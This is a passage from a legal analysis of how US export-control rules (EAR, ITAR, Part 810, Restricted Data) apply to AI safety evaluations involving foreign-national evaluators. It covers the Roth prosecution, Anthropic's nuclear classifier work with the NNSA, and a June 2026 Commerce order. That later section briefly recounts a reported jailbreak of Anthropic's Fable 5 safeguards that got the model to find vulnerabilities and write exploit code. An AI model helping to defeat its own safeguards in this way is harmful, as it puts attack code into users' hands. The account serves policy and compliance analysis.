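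License Exception TSR, which allows some exports of technology to friendly countries, does not cover the Brazilian. Section 740.6 makes the exception available only when national security is the sole reason for the license requirement, and he needs a license for chemical and biological reasons. The company could miss this because entry 1E001 in the control list has "Yes" beside TSR.

The company also faces a stricter review for the Chinese national. BIS reviews applications for these items case by case and denies a license if the export would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. For China, BIS also applies a policy from the national security section of the regulations. A license is still possible in principle, whereas BIS starts from a policy of denial for Russia or Belarus.

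Several of the review factors suit shipments better than they suit foreign colleagues, including the importing country's weapons ambitions, the quality of its export controls and the risk that someone will divert the goods on the way. When a Brazilian national reads a protocol in San Francisco, no goods enter Brazil. Other factors fit better, such as whether the stated end use is appropriate and whether the recipient can handle the material securely, and an employer could offer evidence on both.

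### Why Australia Group membership matters, and its limits

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Australia Group consists of 42 countries and the European Union, all of which control exports of an agreed list of chemicals, biological agents, equipment and technology. The group supports the treaty that bans biological weapons. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) includes the group's lists as one example of how such controls can work in practice. If Canada already restricts exports of the same technology, the United States has less reason to require a license for each transfer to Canada.

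This reasoning is weaker for deemed exports, because Canada's controls are little evidence that a particular Canadian living in California is reliable. The company needs a license to show the Nipah protocol to a Brazilian who has spent a career in biodefense, but not to show it to a Canadian it has barely vetted.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) removed chemical and biological controls on specified pathogens and toxins going to Australia Group members. Compliance advice written before December 2023 may describe stricter rules than those that now apply.

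The Australia Group includes India and Mexico but not Israel or Singapore, so a company cannot infer membership from a country's alliance with the United States. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*, a copy of the official table, lists the group in column A:3, which the company should check for each foreign evaluator. It should not rely on membership of NATO or of the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which appears under A:1.

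An export may need a license even when the chart shows a blank. Part 738 allows export without a license only if none of several general prohibitions applies, including the one on dealing with people who have lost their export privileges. Section 744.4 requires a license when an exporter knows that an item will contribute to chemical or biological weapons. That rule applies worldwide, so the Canadian's nationality would not exempt the company if it knew she was passing protocols to a weapons maker. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also notify a company that a particular export needs a license.

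### What License Exception GOV covers

For people from countries outside the Australia Group, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest License Exception GOV, a standing permission for government-related work. They say it allows exports of controlled technology to foreign agencies and international organizations that work with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefense. The current text appears narrower. As of June 8, 2026, the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* contains no general permission for biodefense.

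The paragraph closest to their description allows exports that support a US government program with a foreign government. It requires an agreement in operation, a contract with a US agency and written authorization from the responsible agency. It also excludes anything controlled for chemical and biological weapons reasons, so a joint biodefense program that met every other condition still could not use it to share the Nipah protocol.

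Other paragraphs lack that exclusion. One covers exports made by or sent to a US agency, either for its own official use or for a government program with foreign partners. It also covers contractors who provide scientific or technical support, but only if they work in a government facility or under a federal employee's direct supervision. The Brazilian might qualify if he supported a federal laboratory's own testing of AI models, but he would not qualify just because the company planned to send its results to that laboratory.

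Another paragraph permits the transfer of technology "in furtherance of a contract" between the exporter and a US agency, if the contract calls for the technology. This is the most promising option for a company that tests models for the government, but it is uncertain because the introduction to this part of the exception refers mainly to exports to US agencies and their personnel. A company that used the paragraph to brief its own Chinese employee would be taking a risk. A company that tests a model on its own initiative before a product launch has no federal contract to rely on for that testing.

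GOV also covers exports to agencies of "cooperating governments", which are most Wassenaar members plus Singapore and Taiwan. The technology must be for the agency's official use within the territory of a cooperating government, and it must not be on the exception's list of exclusions. The list does not name chemical and biological controls as a category, but it refers to items ineligible under another exception, so a company would have to check those too. A British government institute might be able to receive a ricin transcript this way, but a British employee of the company could not, because the provision covers only government agencies. Neither Brazil nor China is a cooperating government, so the provision would not help the Brazilian and Chinese evaluators, who most need an exception.

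The exception does allow one group of foreign specialists, international inspectors working under the Chemical Weapons Convention, to inspect equipment and receive weapons-related technology orally as part of an inspection in the United States. AI evaluators have no comparable provision, although they too may need to learn dangerous information to check whether a danger exists.

### The rule against supporting weapons programs

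A team made up entirely of Americans would avoid every deemed export question, but it would still be subject to section 744.6, which bars US persons from supporting the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a license. The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, current to August 13, 2026, defines support to include any service or employment "you know may assist or benefit" such work.

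The term "US person" is broader here than in the deemed export rules. Under Part 772 of the EAR, it includes anyone in the United States, whatever their nationality or visa. All five members of the team are therefore US persons for this purpose while they work in San Francisco. The citizen and the green card holder remain covered if they move abroad.

Bloomfield and colleagues raise the case of a US citizen who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. The citizen might worry that this counts as assisting in the "design" of a biological weapon and could lead to prison. The rule's wording gives some basis for this worry, because a design can exist only on paper, "may assist" is a low threshold, and the rule does not require a foreign recipient.

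They answer that testing an AI system is fundamentally different from developing a weapon, and that good-faith work to prevent misuse should not count as assistance. The rules' text supports this conclusion. It prohibits support for the design or production of weapons, so there must be some such activity for the evaluator to support. That activity is hard to identify if nobody is trying to make a weapon and the transcript stays in a secure file.

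The rule also requires knowledge. Civil liability under the EAR is generally strict, but here the employment is unlawful only if the person has that knowledge. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so deliberately ignoring warning signs would not protect an evaluator. An evaluator knows that the model has described a weapon, but that is different from knowing that her work may help someone make one. The answer would change if she kept supplying transcripts after learning that a colleague was passing them to a weapons program.

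Bloomfield and colleagues' answer is persuasive, but no express exclusion supports it. Section 744.6 contains detailed exclusions for activities involving advanced chips, including one for published information, but none of these applies to chemical or biological weapons. So although using only public test questions can remove the deemed export problem, a company can't assume that it also removes this concern. Even the exclusion for government employees performing official duties applies only to other parts of the rule. The drafters were more likely thinking of people who work for weapons programs and saw no need to exempt those who try to stop them, but a strict reader could argue that BIS would have written an exclusion for safety testers if it had wanted one.

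Applying for a license would be awkward because the company would have to describe its safety testing as support for a weapons program, a description it disputes. BIS must deny the application if the support would make a material contribution to the weapon, and no license exceptions apply. A company could instead ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether the rule applies. Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS to confirm publicly that genuine biosecurity evaluations need no license under this rule. The text of section 744.6 in force on August 13, 2026, does not include that confirmation.

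## Weapons data under the State Department's rules: the Roth prosecution

The State Department's rules, the ITAR, apply when an evaluation moves from a natural virus or an industrial chemical to a weapon made from it. They carry higher penalties than the Commerce Department's rules and have fewer exemptions. In 2008 a federal jury in Knoxville, Tennessee, convicted John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor, over data from an Air Force drone project. He was imprisoned partly because of what two foreign students saw in an American laboratory. According to Fox News' *Ex-Professor Gets 4 Years for Passing U.S. Military Secrets*, this was the first time the government had used the Arms Export Control Act, the law behind the ITAR, against the sharing of restricted data, as opposed to hardware, at a university.

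### The drone project

Roth taught electrical engineering and specialized in plasma, or ionized gas. He also owned a minority share of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company where his former student Daniel Sherman was a principal. Between May 2004 and June 2007 the company held two Air Force contracts to design plasma actuators as flight controls for a small drone, according to *Government's Trial Brief* by the prosecutors Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie. Roth consulted on the project. The fullest account of what he did is in Judge Martin's 2011 decision, *United States v. Roth*, in which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions.

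Sherman told Roth at the start that the Air Force would pay with "6.2" funds, the Defense Department's budget category for applied research, and Roth knew that this implied export controls. For the second phase, he signed a subcontract acknowledging that the controls applied. Both the contract and the subcontract incorporated regulations that barred foreign nationals from the project.

Roth nevertheless proposed two of his graduate assistants for the work: Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese national. Sherman objected to Dai, so they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without access to it. But Dai eventually obtained the company's weekly reports. Dai also worked with the Force Stand, a device the team had developed to test the actuators and collect data. Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian graduate student, had access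 to the stand several times.

As Dai neared the end of his doctorate, Roth planned to replace him with Nourgostar. Sherman resisted again, and Roth looked for support from the university. An administrator sent him to Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer. Roth told her that the project was military but that its subject was in the public domain. Witherspoon concluded that the data was controlled and told him so by email and telephone. She also warned him not to take anything from the second phase on his upcoming lecture trip to China.

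Roth left for China in May 2006 with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports and a laptop. The laptop held a proposal to the Pentagon's advanced research agency that included controlled information from Boeing's weapons division. Nobody opened the files on the drive or the laptop during the trip. But Roth had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account, and he later gave Nourgostar access to it.

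### The verdict and the appeal

The jury found Roth guilty of 17 counts, although Fox News reported 18: one of conspiracy, fifteen of unlicensed export and one of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Although the Air Force had scrapped the project, the judge said Roth's actions could have caused "harm to the security of the United States," according to Physics Today's *Arms export law breaker to get prison sentence* (2009). Prosecutors never charged either student, according to the Iran Times. The sentence covered the trip to China as well as the students' access, so it is a poor guide to what a court would impose for disclosures between colleagues alone.

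On appeal, Roth argued that the project had not advanced far enough to produce defense articles. The next tests would have used commercially available aircraft, which the Munitions List does not cover, and he had left before anyone fitted an actuator to an aircraft. Judge Martin rejected the argument because the definition of technical data includes information required for design and development, so the controls apply from the earliest stage. The project ultimately aimed to put the actuators on military drones, and Roth admitted that all the data served that eventual use.

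Calling the work basic research would not have helped Roth either. The Defense Department funds basic research under a separate category, 6.1. Under the ITAR, even university research loses the fundamental research exclusion if the government funds it and attaches controls on access and dissemination, as the Air Force did here.

The court also had to decide what "willfully" means in the criminal part of the Arms Export Control Act. Roth argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The court held that the government only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but it approved an instruction telling jurors that negligence, mistake or a good-faith belief that the conduct was lawful was not enough to convict.

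Other courts had mostly taken the same view, although the Eighth Circuit had approved a stricter instruction in 1987. Roth raised the point again in a petition to the Supreme Court, as the Export Law Blog reported, but the petition failed. In 2014 the Fourth Circuit also declined to require knowledge that an item was specifically listed, in a case where a State Department officer tried to ship ammunition from Alabama to Jordan (Davis and McVey, 2014, *Fourth Circuit Holds That Defendant Can Be Guilty of Criminal Violation*).

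Finally, Roth argued that he could not have willfully exported a proposal he never opened. The court found enough evidence that he knew what it contained, because he had discussed the Boeing material with Sherman and knew that the underlying technology was controlled.

### What carries over to an evaluation team

The weekly reports are probably the most useful detail for an AI company. Sherman had identified the right risk and divided the work sensibly, but the data still crossed that division in routine paperwork. An evaluation team could repeat the mistake by keeping a Chinese engineer away from the hazardous prompts and then sending her a weekly summary with sample answers. The laptop points to a second risk, since an evaluator who flies abroad to a conference with unencrypted transcripts may make an ordinary export even if she never opens the files.

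Under the Sixth Circuit's reading, a model's partial answer can count as technical data if the information in it is itself required to design or produce a defense article, even if nobody could build a weapon from it. Evaluators who argued that such an answer was too preliminary to count would have a weak defense, similar to Roth's argument about early stages.

The ruling on willfulness affects how a team should treat legal advice. If a lawyer tells evaluators that a folder of transcripts probably contains technical data, and one of them shares it with a foreign colleague anyway, the lawyer's memo would be evidence of knowledge, much as Witherspoon's email was. A team that has the transcripts reviewed and honestly concludes they are not controlled has a good defense to a criminal charge even if it is wrong, though it could still owe a civil penalty.

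A company in San Francisco would face prosecution in the Ninth Circuit, where the closest precedent is *United States v. Mak* (2012). The appeals court upheld Chi Mak's conviction for conspiring to violate export control laws and trying to export a defense article to China. The trial judge had told the jury that the government must prove the documents were not in the public domain. Prosecutors would presumably carry the same burden in a criminal case about a model's answer. The court also held that the Arms Export Control Act and the ITAR did not violate Mak's First Amendment rights. That makes a free-speech defense harder for an evaluator, though Mak's case involved documents bound for China, not a conversation at work.

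### Where the comparison fails

Roth worked on a weapons project, and the Air Force had identified several of the project's reports as export controlled before he shared anything. All but one page of the proposal on his laptop carried a warning. By contrast, an AI model's answer comes with no contract, marking or program officer who knows what it is for, so nobody knows whether it is technical data until someone with the right expertise reads it.

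The purpose of the work also differs. The Sixth Circuit relied heavily on the project's military objective, and a Defense Department witness testified that the reports could only have been intended for military use. An evaluation is meant to prevent weapons, so a company could argue that the ruling does not apply to it. Prosecutors would reply that a working method for making sarin is technical data regardless of who asks for it. The ITAR definition supports the prosecutors' reading, but Roth's case did not test it because the purpose and the content were both military.

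The court's treatment of the Force Stand is even harder to apply to AI evaluations. The stand counted as a defense article because engineers designed it to collect data for a military drone. An AI company tests a model with software that feeds it questions and records the answers, but no weapon depends on that software.

Part of Judge Martin's reasoning on willfulness also applies poorly to AI. He declined to treat export law like tax law, where the complexity of the rules can excuse an ignorant defendant. He wrote that exporting defense articles takes "educated parties with atypical access to proprietary military weapons, systems, and data." If the Law Reform Institute's test is right, anyone with a chatbot can now obtain technical data by asking an ordinary question, which would make an innocent user more plausible than the court assumed. This argument would help a professional evaluator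 who sets out to elicit weapons instructions less.

### The Munitions List categories

Weapons evaluations are most likely to involve two categories of the Munitions List. Category XIV covers toxicological agents, including chemical and biological agents. It lists chemical warfare agents such as sarin, VX and sulfur mustard, so evaluators need not ask whether a method of making one has a military purpose.

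The biological part is narrower. Ordinary Ebola virus is on the Commerce Department's list, but a genetically modified strain can fall under Category XIV instead. The entry for modified organisms covers about a dozen named agents, including those that cause anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox. It applies when someone could reasonably expect the modification to help the agent survive in the field or defeat detection, protective equipment, immunity or medical treatment. A separate entry covers agents from the Commerce Department's list once they are physically prepared for use as weapons.

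Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American contractor who shares a testing protocol with a British employee of an AI company. If the protocol reveals how to weaponize anthrax spores, sharing it may be an ITAR export. They add that even an informal discussion of how a model could help with such work might need authorization.

Category XVI of the ITAR's munitions list is titled "Nuclear Weapons Related Articles," but it now mainly controls tools that model or simulate the environments nuclear detonations create, and related technical data. The agencies that administer the Atomic Energy Act control most information about building a bomb or producing its fuel.

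On October 1, 2026, the State Department proposed removing some items from the list, rewriting definitions and adding a new exemption, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The department accepted comments until November 30. A company cannot rely on the proposal until the department issues a final rule.

### China and the other countries on the denial list

The version of ITAR section 126.1 on FindLaw, current to January 2025, lists Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela as countries for which the State Department's general policy is to deny licenses. On October 1, 2026, the department removed Syria from this group and began considering applications for it case by case, as Bureaucracy Times reported.

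For other countries, including Russia, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya and Somalia, section 126.1 combines denial with exceptions that are of little use to an evaluator. Russia's main exception is for government space cooperation, Lebanon's is for UN forces or exports that its government authorizes, and many of the others concern peacekeepers or non-lethal equipment. None would cover, for example, a Lebanese engineer who needs to read a transcript in California.

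Companies need to check the list regularly. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the State Department issued a rule on September 18, 2026, that clarified its policy-of-denial provisions and took effect immediately.

The effect on the five-person team is clearest in comparison with the Commerce Department's treatment of a natural virus. The table assumes that the three foreign evaluators have never held any other citizenship or permanent residency, because past citizenships also count under the ITAR.

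| Team member | Growing natural Nipah virus (EAR) | Turning anthrax into a weapon (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No deemed export | No deemed export |
| Iranian-born green card holder | No deemed export | No deemed export |
| Canadian | No license needed | License needed |
| Brazilian | License needed | License needed |
| Chinese national | License needed, with extra review | License needed, under a policy of denial |

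Section 126.1 also requires anyone who knows or has reason to know of a proposed or actual transfer to a listed country to inform DDTC immediately. Since the ITAR treat a release to a Chinese national as an export to China, this duty probably applies when a Chinese evaluator reads technical data on a colleague's screen. The company would then have to report the incident even if its lawyers were still deciding how serious it was.

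The Law Reform Institute concludes in Just Security that a company may have to keep Chinese nationals out of work designed to elicit weapons information, including some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations. It does not think the company has to cut them off from the models altogether. An engineer who uses a model to write software is much less likely to receive a method for weaponizing anthrax than someone whose job is to request one.

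### Why the exemptions help so little

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the ITAR exemptions for exports to Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. A British specialist hired by an AI company could be free to receive some military information under these exemptions and still need authorization to read controlled information about weaponized anthrax.

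The exemption for Britain and Australia also poorly suits individual employees. The State Department created it in August 2024 as part of AUKUS, the two countries' defense partnership with the United States. The department finalized it with changes on December 30, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026). It applies to transfers between authorized users on a specific list, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Trade with Australia and UK Further Liberalized*. A British passport alone does not make an engineer in San Francisco an authorized user.

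Another exemption, in section 125.4(b)(10), allows American universities to disclose unclassified technical data to their own foreign employees. The person must be a regular full-time employee, live in the United States throughout the employment and not come from a country on the denial list. The university must also tell the employee in writing not to pass the data to other foreign persons without approval.

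An AI company cannot use this exemption because it is not a university. The exemption would also be little help to a company that hired a French professor as a consultant, since it covers only what the university discloses. If the university received an evaluation report, it might be able to show the report to the professor. Roth's students could not have qualified under the present terms because they came from China and Iran.

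Section 126.1 makes nearly all exemptions unavailable for nationals of listed countries. The few that remain mostly concern government business, so they do not help a private company brief its own staff.

### Part 810 and nuclear technology

In a nuclear evaluation, Department of Energy regulations (10 CFR Part 810) also apply. They control unclassified nuclear technology and assistance that could help a foreign country produce special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium). The technology includes methods for enriching uranium, operating reactors and reprocessing spent fuel. As under the ITAR and the EAR, sharing it with a foreign person in the United States can require authorization.

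Part 810 gives a general authorization for many transfers to countries on an approved list, which includes Canada, the United Kingdom and Brazil but not China. An American could therefore discuss the design of an ordinary power reactor with the Canadian or the Brazilian on the team without applying for permission, but would need specific authorization to discuss it with the Chinese evaluator.

The general authorization does not cover enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production, the subjects that matter most in a weapons test. These need specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy for every foreign country, including close allies. If a model gave unpublished instructions for enriching uranium, the company would need that authorization before showing them to the Canadian, even though Canada is on the approved list. Part 810 does not cover publicly available information, so the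 company could share a textbook explanation of how a centrifuge works.

Part 810 also makes some allowance for foreign employees at US nuclear facilities, but this allowance depends on access checks under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, which suit a power station but not an AI company's office.

### Restricted Data

The most dangerous nuclear information falls under stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, without any decision by an official.

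The government has applied this idea to people who never had access to secrets. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and worked from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the government could classify what a private citizen had worked out.

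That unresolved question now applies to AI. A model trained on public documents could combine them into a weapon design, much as Morland assembled his article. Under the government's theory, the design could be Restricted Data even if the training data contained no secret documents.

Access to Restricted Data requires authorization, normally a Department of Energy security clearance, and a need for the information. Without that authorization, neither the US citizen nor the green card holder on the team could read the design. If a company responded to the deemed export rules by limiting its nuclear-risk evaluations to Americans, they would still need authorization to read any Restricted Data the model produced.

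### Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration

Anthropic has dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. In *Developing Nuclear Safeguards for AI Through Public-Private Partnership*, published in August 2025, Anthropic wrote that the partnership began in April 2024, when the two started assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear proliferation risk. NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment, so government specialists could ask dangerous questions and judge the answers without sending Anthropic the secrets needed to do so.

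The two organizations then built a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into worrying and harmless ones. The NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators that it could share with Anthropic's technical staff. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic did not give the agency their conversations and instead used artificial prompts to develop and test the program. The classifier was about 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests.

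Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told *Wired* in October 2025 that the indicator list was controlled but not classified, so the company's technical staff and other companies could use it. This means some people without clearances could work on the safeguard, though "controlled" implies that the list was not open to everyone. Neither account gives the nationality or immigration status of the staff who worked with the list, so it is unclear from them whether a British or Chinese engineer at Anthropic could have seen it.

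## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone that day, and the department lifted the controls 18 days later. Before the order, most foreign staff could take part in cyber evaluations under export law.

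### The cyber controls already in force

Since March 2022 the EAR have controlled some of the tools and know-how for breaking into computers. The controls depend on the term "intrusion software", which means software designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract or alter data or make the device run an outsider's instructions. Entry 4D004 on the Commerce Control List covers software specially designed to generate, deliver or command intrusion software. Entry 4E001 covers related technology, including technology for developing intrusion software.

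Neither entry lists finished intrusion software. If a model writes a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), the exploit may therefore not be on the list, even though the model's explanation of how to develop it may be controlled technology. A foreign evaluator who reads the transcript will usually see both.

A general-purpose AI model probably does not fall under 4D004, because its developer did not specially design it to produce intrusion software. A program that an evaluation team builds around the model to find flaws and launch exploits automatically is more likely to be covered. Showing that program's source code to a foreign colleague could be a deemed export, but letting the colleague run a compiled version would not be.

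Entry 4E001 does not apply to vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, so that they can fix it. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the American in San Francisco can explain it to a British engineer at the firm that maintains the software. The exclusion fits less well when the purpose is to score the model, because the colleague who marks the answer is not responsible for fixing the target, which may be a practice system with deliberate flaws.

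BIS controls these items for national security reasons, and under the country chart they require a license for every destination except Canada. License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), in section 740.22 of the EAR, removes that requirement for most recipients and covers deemed exports. It does not cover Iran, North Korea or Cuba, and it restricts what government users in a longer list of countries, including China, can receive. It also restricts exports, but not deemed exports, to private users in China.

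On the five-person team, the Canadian could therefore read a model's instructions for developing intrusion software without a license. The Brazilian and the Chinese national could read them under ACE, but both would need a license to read a protocol for growing Nipah virus. An Iranian citizen on a work visa who had not later gained citizenship or permanent residency elsewhere would need a license to read either.

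A company cannot use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to break into or disrupt a system without the owner's permission. Evaluators who attack only their employer's test machines have that permission. If they used the model to attack a stranger's website, the company could no longer rely on ACE for its foreign staff.

### The launch and the June 12 letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity work.

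Foreign evaluators helped test Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, the British AI Security Institute, private organizations and internal teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release.

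The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Reuters, which saw a copy, reports in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

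Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to impose a license requirement on one company immediately. Rozenshtein explains that this avoids the delay of publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received one as recently as 2025. Those letters concerned goods leaving the country, whereas Anthropic's also covered people already working in its offices.

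The letter binds only the company that receives it, so a foreign engineer barred from using Fable 5 at Anthropic could still have used a comparable model at a competitor. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

Anthropic described the letter as a directive to suspend access by any foreign national, "including foreign national Anthropic employees." Legally, it was a license requirement, so the company could have applied for licenses for particular researchers, but applications take time and the letter took effect immediately.

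The phrase "foreign national" also makes it unclear whether the order covers green card holders, who are foreign nationals in ordinary speech but not foreign persons under the EAR. Mayer Brown describes the requirement as covering any "foreign person". On that reading, the Iranian-born green card holder on the evaluation team could have kept working with the models, but the Canadian could not.

Anthropic says it withdrew the models from all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. This explains why American customers lost access but not what happened inside the company, since an employer normally knows its employees' immigration status. Anthropic does not say in either of its accounts whether its American staff kept using the models internally.

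HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality information, and presumes that the directive was the reason. If Anthropic can identify foreign users, it could comply with a future order by excluding only them. American customers would keep their access, but there would be much less commercial pressure to end the order quickly.

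Some American government testers may also have lost access. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), the National Security Agency's red teams could no longer use Mythos because their authorization had come through Project Glasswing.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government's account comes largely from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whose statements Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a last resort.

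In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company understood the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Anthropic wrote on June 30 that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried reproduced the exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5.

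The exploit makes the government's concern easier to understand, because working attack code is more dangerous than a list of flaws. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't have gotten from a cheaper model, and a foreign employee barred from Fable 5 could have produced the same code with Kimi, an open Chinese model. Anthropic had a strong interest in the result of that comparison, but the government has published no technical evidence against it.

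Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter on June 14. On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. They asked for the technical evaluations behind his decision and asked whether the department had judged all models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*).

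### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the controls in a second letter on June 26, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the letter and put the number of approved institutions at more than 100, including companies and government agencies.

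Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the main provision, under which "a license will no longer be required" to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The provision expressly includes deemed exports. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organizations "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed.

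The second letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1 and kept working with the government to return Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones.

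For Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, the license requirement changed as follows.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 to June 26 | License needed | License needed |
| June 26 to June 30 | License needed | No license needed |
| From June 30 | No license needed | No license needed |

Anthropic's commitments included giving the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, reporting significant jailbreaks quickly, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. As Anthropic describes them, none of these commitments restricts its evaluators by nationality.

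### The two legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown, the June 12 letter cited two sources of authority. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the department to impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The statute lists informing a person that a license is required as an example of an interim control, so the department had good grounds for using a letter. Its authority to skip the steps that come before a control is less clear. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology and, if not, why it could skip that process. The department would also have to show that a finished model counts as "technology."

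The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared this would happen. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to base a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person on rules tied to specific countries.

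The department could answer that technology is often diverted through third countries. Semafor had reported American concern that Mythos had gone to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. That risk could justify checking customers in friendly countries. It is a much weaker reason to bar a Canadian researcher in San Francisco whom Anthropic has already vetted, and an American employee could also pass information to a foreign intelligence service.

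### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Most people use Fable 5 over the internet. The model runs on a server, and the user never receives a copy of it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated similar arrangements as outside its rules, taking the position that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown says industry has relied widely on these opinions.

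BIS concluded in its 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In its 2011 opinion, on deemed exports, BIS concluded that a cloud company did not need licenses for foreign network administrators who might see its customers' controlled data, because the company was not the exporter of that data. Anthropic could rely less on the 2011 opinion, since it decides who can use its models and what safeguards the models have.

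The government's best reply is that these opinions were conditional. Wiley notes that BIS found no export only if the foreign user received no code, license key or controlled technology. A user who gets an answer from Fable 5 containing controlled technology does not meet that condition. This would let BIS control such answers, but not obviously every use of the model, including translating a menu.

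In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. On June 30, with the bill still pending, Mayer Brown argued that it reflects a judgment in Congress that BIS needs more authority. That is some evidence against the order, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. BIS's own opinions are better evidence because they record how the agency understood its rules.

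The objection also doesn't apply equally to all of Anthropic's foreign staff. It holds for a salesperson who uses Fable 5 through the same interface as a customer, but it is weaker for an engineer who can open the model's source code or copy its weights, because that access could release the item itself.

### Weights, outputs and access

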